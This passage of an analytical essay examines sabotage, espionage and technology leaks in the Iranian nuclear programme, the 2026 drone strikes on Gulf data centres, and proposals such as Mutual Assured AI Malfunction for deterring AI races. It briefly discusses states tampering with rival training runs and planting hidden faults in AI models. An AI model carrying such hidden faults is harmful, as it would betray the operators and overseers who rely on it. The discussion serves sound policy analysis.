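Stuxnet was a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges separated uranium-235 by spinning a gas about a thousand times a second. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that American and Israeli intelligence had built the worm together, though neither government has admitted it. Stuxnet took over the equipment that set the centrifuges' speed. About once a month, it either drove them a third too fast for 15 minutes or slowed them almost to a stop for 50 minutes. Meanwhile, it replayed earlier, normal readings on the operators' screens.

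The Stuxnet attack depended on good spying. The worm searched for groups of 164 centrifuges, which was how Iran had arranged them at Natanz, and left other machines alone, so its writers must have known the plant in detail. The control system was not connected to the internet, so somebody also had to carry the worm inside or infect the computer of a contractor who would bring it in.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Natanz throughout, so the figures for the damage are good. The number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell from 4,920 in mid-2009 to 3,772 at the end of January 2010, and did not recover to about 4,800 until November. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that the worm had destroyed about 1,000 machines. Yet Natanz produced over a third more low-enriched uranium per month in 2010 than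 in 2009, because Iran got more out of the machines that still worked.

Officials in the Obama administration put the delay from the worm at 18 months to two years, which is close to the time Iran needed to get the same number of centrifuges running again. But a bomb needs uranium, and Iran's uranium output never fell. It would presumably have grown faster without the worm, so there was some delay, though probably much less than the officials thought.

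According to the same newspaper, one purpose of the worm was to convince Israel that it did not need to bomb. Israeli ministers seriously discussed an attack between 2010 and 2012 but never ordered one. Sabotage was only part of the reason, since the Americans opposed an attack and some of Israel's own commanders doubted it would work.

Diplomats made better use of the time. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran removed about 13,000 centrifuges, roughly thirteen times as many as Stuxnet had destroyed, and shipped nearly all its enriched uranium abroad. American estimates of how long Iran would need to make the material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year.

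### From sabotage to bombing

Assassins killed four Iranian scientists between January 2010 and January 2012, and Iran blamed Israel. A fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a car bomb and later ran Iran's atomic energy organisation. Israel killed him on the first day of the June 2025 war.

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about half a ton of files on a nuclear bomb project that Iran had mostly stopped in 2003. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented the files on television on 30 April, and President Trump left the 2015 agreement eight days later. He had long wanted to leave, so the theft probably changed how he defended the decision more than the decision itself. Still, the case fits poorly with the hope that knowing more about a rival calms people down. The files were mostly about the past, and inspectors were then reporting that Iran was keeping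 to the agreement.

Later attacks may have led Iran to speed up its nuclear program. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the old bomb project. Within a week Iran's parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20 percent and restricted inspections. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and two days later Iran announced that it would enrich to 60 percent, most of the way to the roughly 90 percent that bomb designers want. Iran was bargaining over a return to the 2015 agreement and might have taken these steps anyway for leverage. Still, a state considering sabotage has to allow for the risk that the target will respond by speeding up its program.

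According to the IAEA, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent by 13 June 2025, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Israel attacked that day. Its agents had smuggled drones into Iran beforehand and launched them at air defences and missile launchers. Its intelligence services knew where the leading scientists lived, and by Israel's count the attacks killed more than a dozen of them. On 22 June the United States dropped 14 of its heaviest conventional bombs on Natanz and on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain.

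| Action | What it removed | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | American officials: 18 to 24 months' delay. Uranium output kept rising |
| Agreement of 2015 | About 13,000 centrifuges and nearly all the enriched uranium | Time to make material for one bomb rose from 2–3 months to about 12 |
| Strikes of June 2025 | Most of the enrichment capacity | First American intelligence report: a few months' delay. Pentagon in July: one to two years |

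The bombing also left outsiders knowing much less about the programme. Before the war, inspectors could report Iran's uranium stock to a tenth of a kilogram. Iran suspended cooperation with them on 2 July, and after that they could not say where the uranium was. In Bas and Coe's model, an observer that stops getting reports grows more suspicious each year, even if the programme is not advancing.

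The next attack came only eight months later, well within the delay the Pentagon had estimated. American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026 (Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, 2026). In mid-September, Tangermann wrote that the war still showed no signs of letting up (*Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, 2026).

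Sabotage did not prevent this war, though it may have helped postpone it. Each act of sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear program for a while, but only the 2015 agreement made the delay more lasting. After the United States left the agreement, sabotage alone did not stop Iran from enriching more uranium than ever.

### What Iraq learned from Osirak

If sabotage only delays a weapons programme, bombing may also only delay it. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was almost ready to start. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. Many people still cite the raid as proof that one strike can end a nuclear programme, since Iraq never built a bomb.

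Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer came to a different conclusion in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources. She found that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that IAEA inspectors and French technicians would have been watching it. Before the raid, Iraq was drifting towards the ability to build a bomb but had no proper weapons programme. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein released his best nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and had him start a secret weapons programme. Iraq turned from plutonium to enriching uranium, which was slower and harder but much easier to hide. Despite much waste, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon ten years later.

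Secrecy kept most of Iraq's nuclear sites off the American-led coalition's target list when the Gulf War began in January 1991. The list had two nuclear sites; according to the US Air Force's survey of the war, inspectors later found more than twenty. Ending the programme required Iraq's defeat in the war and intrusive inspections.

The raid therefore delayed a programme that scarcely existed and helped to create one that Israel could not see. Iraq might have decided to build a bomb anyway during its long war with Iran, in which case the raid did delay the bomb by forcing Iraq onto a slower route. Even so, it made it harder for spies to gather the intelligence that any second strike would have needed. A worm like Stuxnet is less likely to drive a programme into hiding, because the victim may blame its own engineers and leave the plant where it is.

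### Drones over the Gulf

Iran responded to the strikes of 2026 in part with the first military attack on a large commercial cloud company. On Sunday 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm, and a nearby explosion damaged a third site in Bahrain. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Amazon divides its data centres in the UAE into three "availability zones", kept apart so that one can fail without the others. Two of the three went offline, and banking and payment services failed with them, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

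Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain site again later in March, and in July Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's main centre there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). By September Amazon had given up on restoring its Bahrain facility and one of the UAE zones, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers lost their data permanently.

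Iran was retaliating, not trying to stop an AI project, and the data centres it hit mostly served ordinary businesses. Still, the attacks showed that a middling military power can put large data centres out of action for more than half a year with drones that cost very little compared with the computers inside.

The drone strikes are weaker evidence of how far such attacks would set back a country's AI. Amazon said in an update carried by StatusGator, a service that tracks outages, that most customers had been able to resume operations in other regions of the world. Keeping copies in a neighbouring zone had not been enough, because the drones reached two zones on the same day. A developer training a large model would find it harder to move than a bank would, because training needs tens of thousands of scarce chips in one place. But the Gulf is within easy reach of Iranian drones, while most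 American data centres are an ocean away from China.

### A ladder for AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence based on this sort of interference, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They predict that no great power will let a rival build a superintelligence that only the rival controls, since the rival could dominate everyone else, or could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. They therefore expect states to sabotage each other's most threatening projects. If all states know this, they argue, none will make an open bid for dominance.

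Hendrycks and colleagues imagine states escalating in steps. Espionage comes first, to find out what the rival is doing. Covert sabotage follows, in which hackers or blackmailed employees tamper with a training run so that the finished model performs poorly, much as Stuxnet damaged centrifuges. If that fails, a state might openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply or cooling. The next step is missile strikes on the data centre, which they think are probably unnecessary, and beyond that is wider war.

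The name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after a first strike. However, MAIM works by prevention, as a state would sabotage a project it feared without having been attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and compare MAIM to the "ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They wrote that in September 2025, five months before the second attack on Iran.

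MAIM is partly a forecast that states will sabotage one another and partly advice on how to do it safely, and the forecast could be right even if the advice is bad. The advice includes telling rivals which projects would provoke an attack, agreeing on inspections and building data centres far from cities.

### Would a rival see it coming?

Sabotage can replace war only if the saboteur knows when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that states often won't know. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm leaves no trace visible to satellites. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although DeepSeek was not hiding its work. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for an intelligence service to follow, especially when it has to watch a dozen or more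 companies at once.

Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and sabotage a harmless project, or miss a new design and find out too late. He also notes that a spy who can watch a project can usually steal from it too, so the victim cannot tell whether it has an observer or a thief.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates these dangers. Even without MAIM, they argue, poor visibility would tempt states to attack early, and MAIM at least includes a proposal for inspections. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a forecast but a weaker one of MAIM as advice, because a government that has announced it will sabotage dangerous projects has staked its reputation on judging which projects are dangerous, and it may be unable to do so.

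Iran's nuclear program was easier to observe than an AI project would be, and Israel still attacked it. Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium but not its intentions. In March 2025 the American director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building a bomb, and Israel attacked three months later. With an AI project, observers would disagree about the rival's capabilities as well as its intentions.

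### Where is the line?

A threat works best if the other side knows what will trigger it. *Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that worries about losing control of AI, lists seven conditions for deterrence. The first is that a rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line. Two others are that the deterrer can monitor the line and that the threatened harm outweighs the rival's gain.

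In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that AI development offers such a line. A nuclear launch is a single unmistakable event, whereas the United States could approach superintelligence in steps so small that none seems worth a war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise the same problem in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They fear that if nobody knows when the critical moment has come, each side will watch the other with near paranoia, and the outcome could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

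Hendrycks and Khoja answer with a specific line, an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved and each generation builds the next. They add that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid.

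Iran once faced a red line of this kind. In September 2012 Netanyahu held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and marked the point at which Iran would have nearly enough medium-enriched uranium for a weapon. Inspectors were measuring the stock, and Iran stayed below the mark by turning part of it into reactor fuel, but it went on installing centrifuges, which the line did not cover. A red line against AI improving itself without human help would be vaguer than Netanyahu's. AI already does much of the research at the leading companies, and a foreign government would have no instrument for detecting the day when human researchers were no longer needed.

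Sabotage also depends on how much time a rival has to react. David Abecassis, another critic, has argued that a recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections run from months to years. Stuxnet took years to prepare, but if those projections are right, a rival would have time for covert sabotage, at least if it already had access.

### Would the delay be long enough?

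Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would hold a determined rival back for long. Companies can rebuild data centres and move training elsewhere. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats the RAND commentary's argument that neither China nor the United States could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI is more fragile than that. The best chips come through a supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that burying them is hard. In the Gulf, drones did lasting damage to a few buildings, but these were a small part of Amazon's network, which kept working.

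The delay a saboteur needs depends on the gap between the rivals. Israel wanted to hold Iran back for decades. Chinese AI developers are roughly half a year behind American ones, so a single act of sabotage that delayed the Americans by six months could let China catch up. Sabotage may therefore do more in an AI race than it did at Natanz. But the saboteur cannot count on repeating it. If each success delays the victim by six months and gives it an even chance of finding and fixing the vulnerability, the saboteur can expect two successes, or a year's delay in total. That would be more than enough to close today's gap, but it would not keep a richer rival from pulling ahead again.

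Covert sabotage can delay a weapons programme, but it deters less than the threat of attack because it damages only the programme and not the rest of the country. In the earlier example of arming in secret, a finished weapon was worth 10 to the target, the programme cost 1, and an attack caused a further loss of 5. The target gave up once spies had a 60 percent chance of catching it. If the target faces sabotage instead of attack, it avoids the loss of 5, so building is worth 10(1 - s) - 1, where s is the chance that sabotage succeeds. The target then keeps trying until s reaches 90 percent, and nothing in the record of Natanz suggests that sabotage succeeds that often.

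Rehman and colleagues put the same objection in words. A state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is wrecked by a rival, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a rival might race regardless, but argue that the threat would still push it towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection. They add that if it ignored every warning, others would at least know what kind of rival they faced. The last point is the most persuasive. The first holds only if the saboteur can tell dangerous methods from safe ones, which is again the problem of observation.

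### Would it stay below the level of war?

Nobody has tested the escalation ladder between two nuclear powers. In 2018 the American government declared that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging non-nuclear attack on its infrastructure, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that a Chinese cyberattack on AI could count as one. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If so, their threat of sabotage is a bluff, and the Americans may treat it as one.

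The reply is that nobody has to start with severe measures. Delaney thinks small early steps would send a message and leave both sides time to talk. This is plausible for the first few steps, since states already hack each other constantly and almost never go to war over it. It is less plausible for more severe ones. Covert sabotage sends no message if the victim takes it for an accident. If the victim recognises it, its leader has to respond to an attack by a government that has just said more are coming.

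Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the contest between the United States and China as a game. In the simplest version, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both do. Root finds that powerful new weapons and the possibility of striking first make things worse, and that shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control could make some cooperation possible.

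That result supports MAIM's forecast that rivals will sabotage each other, but it undercuts the promise that the threat of sabotage will deter them. Deterrence succeeds when nobody has to carry out the threat. In Root's first game, both sides carry it out and end up poorer than if neither had.

Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would feel threatened, a 60 percent chance that it would then do serious damage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work as predicted.

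The same figures imply, though he does not spell this out, that in about 17 cases in a hundred China does serious damage to American AI and the United States refuses to back down. In those cases sabotage would not have replaced war, and might well have started one. In the other 58, China either does not feel threatened enough to act or does not do enough damage to matter. All three numbers are one researcher's guesses, and he notes that they affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to fight back.

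### Should developers leave a door open?

If sabotage is the safer alternative to bombing, then very good security is a problem. Hendrycks and colleagues argue against securing AI projects so well that a superpower could not interfere with them. Delaney concludes that, if one prefers MAIM to an American race for dominance, developers should not aim for the fifth and highest of RAND's security levels, which is meant to stop a leading state's top-priority operations. Rivals could then see what developers were doing, and their cyberattacks would work, so they would have less need for missiles.

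Iran's history gives this some support. If nobody can hack a project, a frightened rival can stop it only by force. Natanz was open to inspectors and vulnerable to a computer worm. Fordow was inside a mountain, and the Americans attacked it with the heaviest conventional bombs they had.

But an intruder who can watch a project or spoil its training run can usually copy the model too. If developers stop at the fourth level, any highly capable state that wants the model badly enough could steal it, including states they had no wish to reassure. Some defenders of MAIM are not worried by this, since theft also narrows the gap between rivals, and one has suggested counting theft as a form of sabotage.

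The leader is unlikely to see it that way. Judging by the earlier examples, a small chance of theft can alarm the leader, while only near-certain theft reassures the follower. Security that works half the time could therefore be worse than either strong or weak security, because it leaves the leader afraid of losing its lead without assuring the follower that it can steal what it needs.

Tampering with a rival's models can create new dangers. Delaney points out that China might plant hidden faults in American models, or only claim to have done so, and that the United States could then not trust them for military work. That would serve the purpose of MAIM, but a hidden fault could do serious harm if the model were already connected to a power grid.

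Arnold thinks that foreign spies find it much harder to get into Chinese laboratories than into American ones. If the United States went first in forgoing the best security, China could easily see what American laboratories were doing, while the United States would learn very little in return. Inspections would be a better way to let rivals see each other's work, because both sides would have to agree to them and inspectors could do their work without taking the model weights. Hendrycks and Khoja would like to move towards inspections, using chips that report their location and AI systems that help inspect data centres. Arnold objects that much of this technology does not exist yet.

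The argument has no practical effect yet, because no developer is close to the fifth level. It will matter if a government offers to help one get there. The case for refusing that help seems weak, because the developer would certainly lose secrets and could only hope that a rival would use its access just to watch and occasionally interfere.

### Riding it out

Mueller, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, has since worked with Frelinger on an alternative they call AGI Rideout. Its aim is for the United States to be able to survive whatever happens on the way to AGI, rather than to win the race or slow it. The country would build an AI industry that can absorb an attack and prepare defences against the weapons that a rival's AI might produce. Their inspiration is the Cold War, when changes on both sides made a surprise attack less rewarding.

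Mazarr's proposal is similar. He would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, keep watching each other closely and stay roughly level, while each spreads out and protects its data centres. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on each side's ability to hit back after a first strike, because it would keep both sides permanently ready to strike first.

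These plans combine two kinds of resilience that affect a rival differently. Hardening an AI project makes it harder to sabotage, which frightens a follower that is counting on sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque, heavily protected race would invite panic. Hardening a country against other people's AI doesn't frighten rivals in the same way. A follower that can keep its networks running under attack has less to lose when the leader finishes first, as does one with a secure nuclear arsenal.

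Whether this is possible depends on how superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects a thousand small advances, uneven across fields and slow to turn into military power, which would give each country time to repair its weak points as it finds them. If one laboratory instead leapt so far ahead that no defence worked, a resilient follower would be in nearly the same position as a fragile one, and would have spent money on shelters that it could have spent on spying. The Gulf attacks fit Mazarr's picture better, though they are only weak evidence. Amazon lost buildings and some of what was inside them, but customers who could move their work elsewhere soon resumed it.

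## Do leaks speed a race up or slow it down?

In the examples so far, theft moves the follower closer to the leader without changing how fast the leader advances, but in practice it might change that too. A leader that expects to lose its discoveries may spend less on making them, and a follower that expects to steal them may do less research of its own. Leakage, meaning any flow of technical knowledge to a rival that the leader did not intend, could therefore slow a race down while narrowing the gap. But it also means that two states don't both have to pay for the same discovery, and they can spend the savings on advancing faster.

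### Who pays for research that a rival can copy?

Economists call such leaks spillovers. In *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance* (1984), Michael Spence modelled companies that can each use all of their own research and a fraction θ of everyone else's. If n companies each need an amount of knowledge z, each pays for only z/(1 + θ(n - 1)). If two companies leak nothing, each pays for all the knowledge it needs, so half of their total spending is duplication. If half of all research leaks, each pays for two-thirds of what it needs, and if everything leaks, each pays for half.

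Leaks therefore make progress cheaper for the group, but they also make research less attractive to each company, because part of what it pays for helps its competitors. Spence pointed out that a government can subsidise research to restore the incentive without losing the savings. Two rival states have no government above them to do this.

Suppose a leader can fund a project that costs 40 and produces a technology that stays useful for ten years. The technology is worth 10 a year while the leader alone has it and 2 a year once the follower has copied it. If the secret lasts five years, the technology is worth 60, so the leader funds the project. If the secret leaks after one year, the technology is worth only 28, so the leader does not fund it. The leader breaks even if the secret lasts two and a half years.

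The leader could also pay for better security. If an extra 15 spent on guards, vetting and isolated computers made the secret last five years instead of one, the project would be worth funding again, with 5 left over. But more than a quarter of the money would go to secrecy rather than research.

A state in a race also has to consider what happens if it does nothing. Suppose the follower would finish its own version in five years, and the leader would then lose 5 a year for the remaining five. The leader loses 12 if it funds the project and the work leaks after a year, but 25 if it does nothing, so it funds the project. Fear of coming second can keep a state spending on research that it expects a rival to steal.

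That changes if the leader can steal too. If it could copy the follower's version after a year, it would lose only 5 by doing nothing, so it would rather wait. Each side might then hold back, hoping the other will do the research. But according to *Spillover feedback loops and strategic complements in R&D*, a company may do more research when knowledge leaks in both directions, because its leaked knowledge improves its rivals' work and some of that improvement leaks back. This works best for companies that care more about their own efficiency than about taking business from competitors, so it applies less well to two states that fear each other.

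### Do victims of theft cut their research?

Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known cases of economic espionage against American companies, four-fifths of them for China's benefit. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending were both about 40 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Neither fell after failed attempts, which makes it less likely that the losses appear because spies pick companies that are about to decline.

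Kao and Tadepalli note that competition can push research either way. A company may work harder to escape a rival that is catching up, or it may give up because there is less profit to win. They conclude that the second effect was stronger. However, research spending fell by about the same proportion as revenue, so the companies may have kept spending the same share of their revenue on research. A government does not lose tax revenue when someone steals a weapon design. After the Soviet test of 1949, the United States worked harder and started on the hydrogen bomb.

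These figures may also overstate the harm. *Surprisingly Small* (Searle and Vivian, 2021) studied the listed companies named as victims in American criminal cases over trade secrets and found that they suffered surprisingly little harm. Even in Kao and Tadepalli's data, the losses were concentrated in industries that do little research, where an established technology can earn money for years. Advanced AI depends on heavy research, and a stolen model is soon out of date.

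The victims showed little sign of becoming more secretive. They went on filing patents with foreign inventors, hiring Chinese science graduates and doing business in China. Kao and Tadepalli find this puzzling, given the losses. They did not measure spending on security, though, and AI developers have begun to lose time to security as well as spend money on it. Anthropic decided to delay training its next model partly for security reasons.

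### What East Germany got for its spying

The best evidence on how theft affects the thief comes from East Germany. Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to communist countries, and the Stasi, the East German secret police, stole much of what East German industry could not buy. Its foreign intelligence branch recorded every delivery from its spies in a database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses this database to estimate what the spying was worth.

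The database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 1968 to 1989, with the date, source and keywords for each. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to sort the items into 16 industries. About two-thirds of the items they could sort concerned computers and electronics. For each industry, they measured the gap between West and East German productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital. They compared the change in this gap over three years with the information that had arrived in the previous three years.

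Industries that received more stolen information later closed more of the gap. A fairly large increase in the flow, of one standard deviation, reduced the gap by about 7 percent. But the Stasi might have sent its spies to industries that were going to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson looked for changes in the flow that the Stasi had not planned. They first predicted the flow from the informants already in place in 1970, whose placement could not reflect later priorities. Then they used the departure of productive informants, many of whom had presumably retired, changed jobs or come close to exposure. Both methods gave larger effects than the simple comparison.

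They also checked 18 other developed countries, which had no access to the Stasi's information. If the deliveries had merely coincided with a slowdown in particular West German industries, those countries should have gained on West Germany too, but on the whole they did not.

East Germany's overall gain from spying was modest. In 1989 West German industry was about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry, and without spying it would have been about 3.1 times as productive. The effect was bigger in computers and electronics, where the ratio was 5.2 and would have been 6.6 without spying. East Germany still fell further behind in that sector, despite two decades of stealing from companies such as IBM and Siemens.

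The final version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2020), more than doubled the estimate. It found that East German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower relative to West Germany's without espionage. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the gain at roughly 10 billion euros a year. On either estimate, the gain far exceeded the cost of the spying, since the operating budget of the whole foreign intelligence branch was about 30 million marks a year at the end of the 1980s. Even so, most of the productivity gap between East and West Germany remained.

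### Did stealing replace research?

In the 2017 version, industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. A one-standard-deviation increase in the flow of information was associated with a drop in applications of about half the average rate. This result is statistically weaker than the main one, and patents are an imperfect measure of research, partly because a company can hardly patent a design it has stolen. But if the result is right, East Germany would have done more of its own research without the spies. Glitz and Meyersson's simulation implies that this research would have made up for about a quarter of the loss from not having them.

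In an interview with *Science*, part of which OODA Loop reposted, Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader". In the same article, the historian Kristie Macrakis argued that easy access to secrets had discouraged East Germany from investing in research. The country had successfully copied an IBM mainframe, but its attempt to make a one-megabit memory chip required far more spying and smuggled equipment, and she called the computing effort "a fiasco".

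Macrakis probably overstates the damage from spying. Later research on individual East German companies, summarised by the German institute ZEW, found that those that received more stolen information were more likely to be privatised successfully after reunification. Better companies may have received more information to begin with, but the spying probably did not ruin them.

Two other findings from the Stasi archive are more worrying for a follower that relies on theft. Stolen information helped most in industries already close to the West German level and had no clear effect in those furthest behind. A follower therefore needs good engineers and its own research to benefit from theft, and theft may weaken both. Most of the benefit also came from the roughly 3 percent of assessed items that the Stasi rated "very valuable". In a talk at the Hoover Institution (2024), the economist Milan Quentel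 said that the top 5 percent of East German spies supplied around 60 to 70 percent of the high-value information.

A leader could therefore cut off most of the follower's benefit from espionage by catching a few spies. A follower that had neglected its own research would then face the kind of sudden decline that tempts a state to attack.

East German spying does not seem to have reduced West German research. Glitz and Meyersson found no effect on West Germany's patents or productivity growth. This is probably because East German companies hardly competed with West German ones, so the victims lost few customers to the theft. The American companies in Kao and Tadepalli's study, by contrast, often competed with the thief. A military race is more like the American case, since one side's gain is the other's loss. But unlike a company, the leading side in a military race also has fear as a reason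 to keep spending.

### How one leak created several programmes

A leak can also bring new states into a race. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor of URENCO, a company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to enrich uranium for power stations. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at URENCO's plant in Almelo, helping to translate secret German documents on centrifuges. That September, four months after India's first nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister offering his help. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of the parts suppliers.

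The list of suppliers was nearly as useful as the designs, because Pakistan could not make some components itself but could buy them from European companies. It was producing highly enriched uranium by the mid-1980s and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Pakistan had decided to seek a bomb before Khan offered his services, but he gave it a much faster way to build one.

Khan then sold the technology through a network that supplied Iran from 1987, North Korea in the 1990s and Libya from 1997. Iraq turned down an offer in 1990 because it suspected a trap. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme that December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004 and later retracted his confession.

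The buyers' results varied, and tacit knowledge was again hard to buy. Libya bought thousands of parts and a warhead design, but it lacked the engineers to use them and never enriched a useful amount of uranium. Iran had drawings and sample machines, but still needed almost twenty years to get from its first purchase to its first enriched uranium.

URENCO's own governments were not racing against Pakistan, so the leak had little effect on how fast they worked. It mattered because it created new pairs of rivals. India reportedly considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant in the early 1980s. Khan also passed the technology on, and some of the new owners had enemies strong enough to attack them. The centrifuges that Stuxnet damaged at Natanz in Iran descended from the design Khan had taken from the Netherlands, as did many of those that Israel and the United States bombed in 2025. One could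 argue that the theft would have made war less likely if it had only helped Pakistan keep up with India.

### Could one project pull away from all the others?

If leaks always keep competitors close together, no state can expect to gain a decisive lead, so each has less to fear from its rivals. In a long series of blog posts in late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether this would hold for AI. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting a "fast, local increase in capability". He thought one AI would improve itself over weeks or even hours until it was far more intelligent than anything else. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting gradual progress over decades or centuries, with many inventors building on one another's work.

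Hanson compared AI projects to companies competing to make the next mobile phone. The more they can learn about each other's work, the more they copy the leader, and the smaller the differences between them become. He also thought that a capable AI would need a huge number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge. He expected projects to buy, sell and copy these, so a project that tried to develop everything alone would fall behind those that shared.

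Yudkowsky replied that what one AI had learned would be of little use to another with a different design. He also thought that a small lead could be decisive, because if an AI could improve itself enormously within days, a rival a few months behind would have no time to copy anything.

Hanson has been right so far about copying. AI developers have settled on broadly similar designs, and distillation is the kind of transfer that Yudkowsky doubted. The speed of improvement is harder to judge. In October 2017 the company DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go and within three days surpassed the version that had beaten a world champion. Yudkowsky saw this fast, local jump as support for his view. But the lead lasted only about half a year. By the following May, Facebook had used DeepMind's published description to build a program that beat professional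 players. The lead might have lasted longer if DeepMind had kept the method secret, and it would have mattered more if the program had been able to design its own successor.

Even if every idea leaked, projects would not all be equal. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that when everyone has access to better methods and cheaper chips, more developers can afford to reach any given level of performance. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a program to recognise images with 93 percent accuracy fell from over $1,000 to $5. But the developer with the most money can use the same improvements to go further than before, so it still reaches each new capability first. The others catch up only if improvements beyond some level of performance are worth little. Leaks would therefore add competitors, as Khan did, without removing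 the leader's advantage.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats the dispute mainly as a question of timing. He looks at past races, including those for the atomic bomb and the first satellite, and finds that the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. If AI took days or weeks to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, one project would probably finish that transition before the next one started. If it took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. If it took months, either could happen.

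The same lag in time produces a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Suppose the follower is always six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and even if spies cut the lag to one month, the follower would still have only half the leader's capability.

Bostrom also gives a reason to expect fewer leaks once AI does most of the work. A company or government laboratory has employees whom a rival can bribe or hire away, and its secrets become harder to keep as it grows. The parts of an AI system could all share the goals of the whole, so a foreign intelligence service would have no unhappy employee to recruit. This argument is persuasive for informants like Fuchs or Khan, provided the AI is loyal to its owners. It does not apply to hackers, who could still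 copy the model from the computers it runs on.

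## Does secrecy make a race more dangerous?

If AI projects become harder to spy on, as Bostrom suggests, rivals will know less about one another. That might be good, because besides the danger of war, a team in a hurry may cut corners and cause an accident that harms everyone. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller feared that an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that some of them kept worrying until after the first test.

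Several researchers have modelled how the risk of such an accident depends on what rivals know about each other. They reach different conclusions about whether ignorance or openness is safer, mostly because they make different assumptions about how a race is won.

### Trading safety for speed

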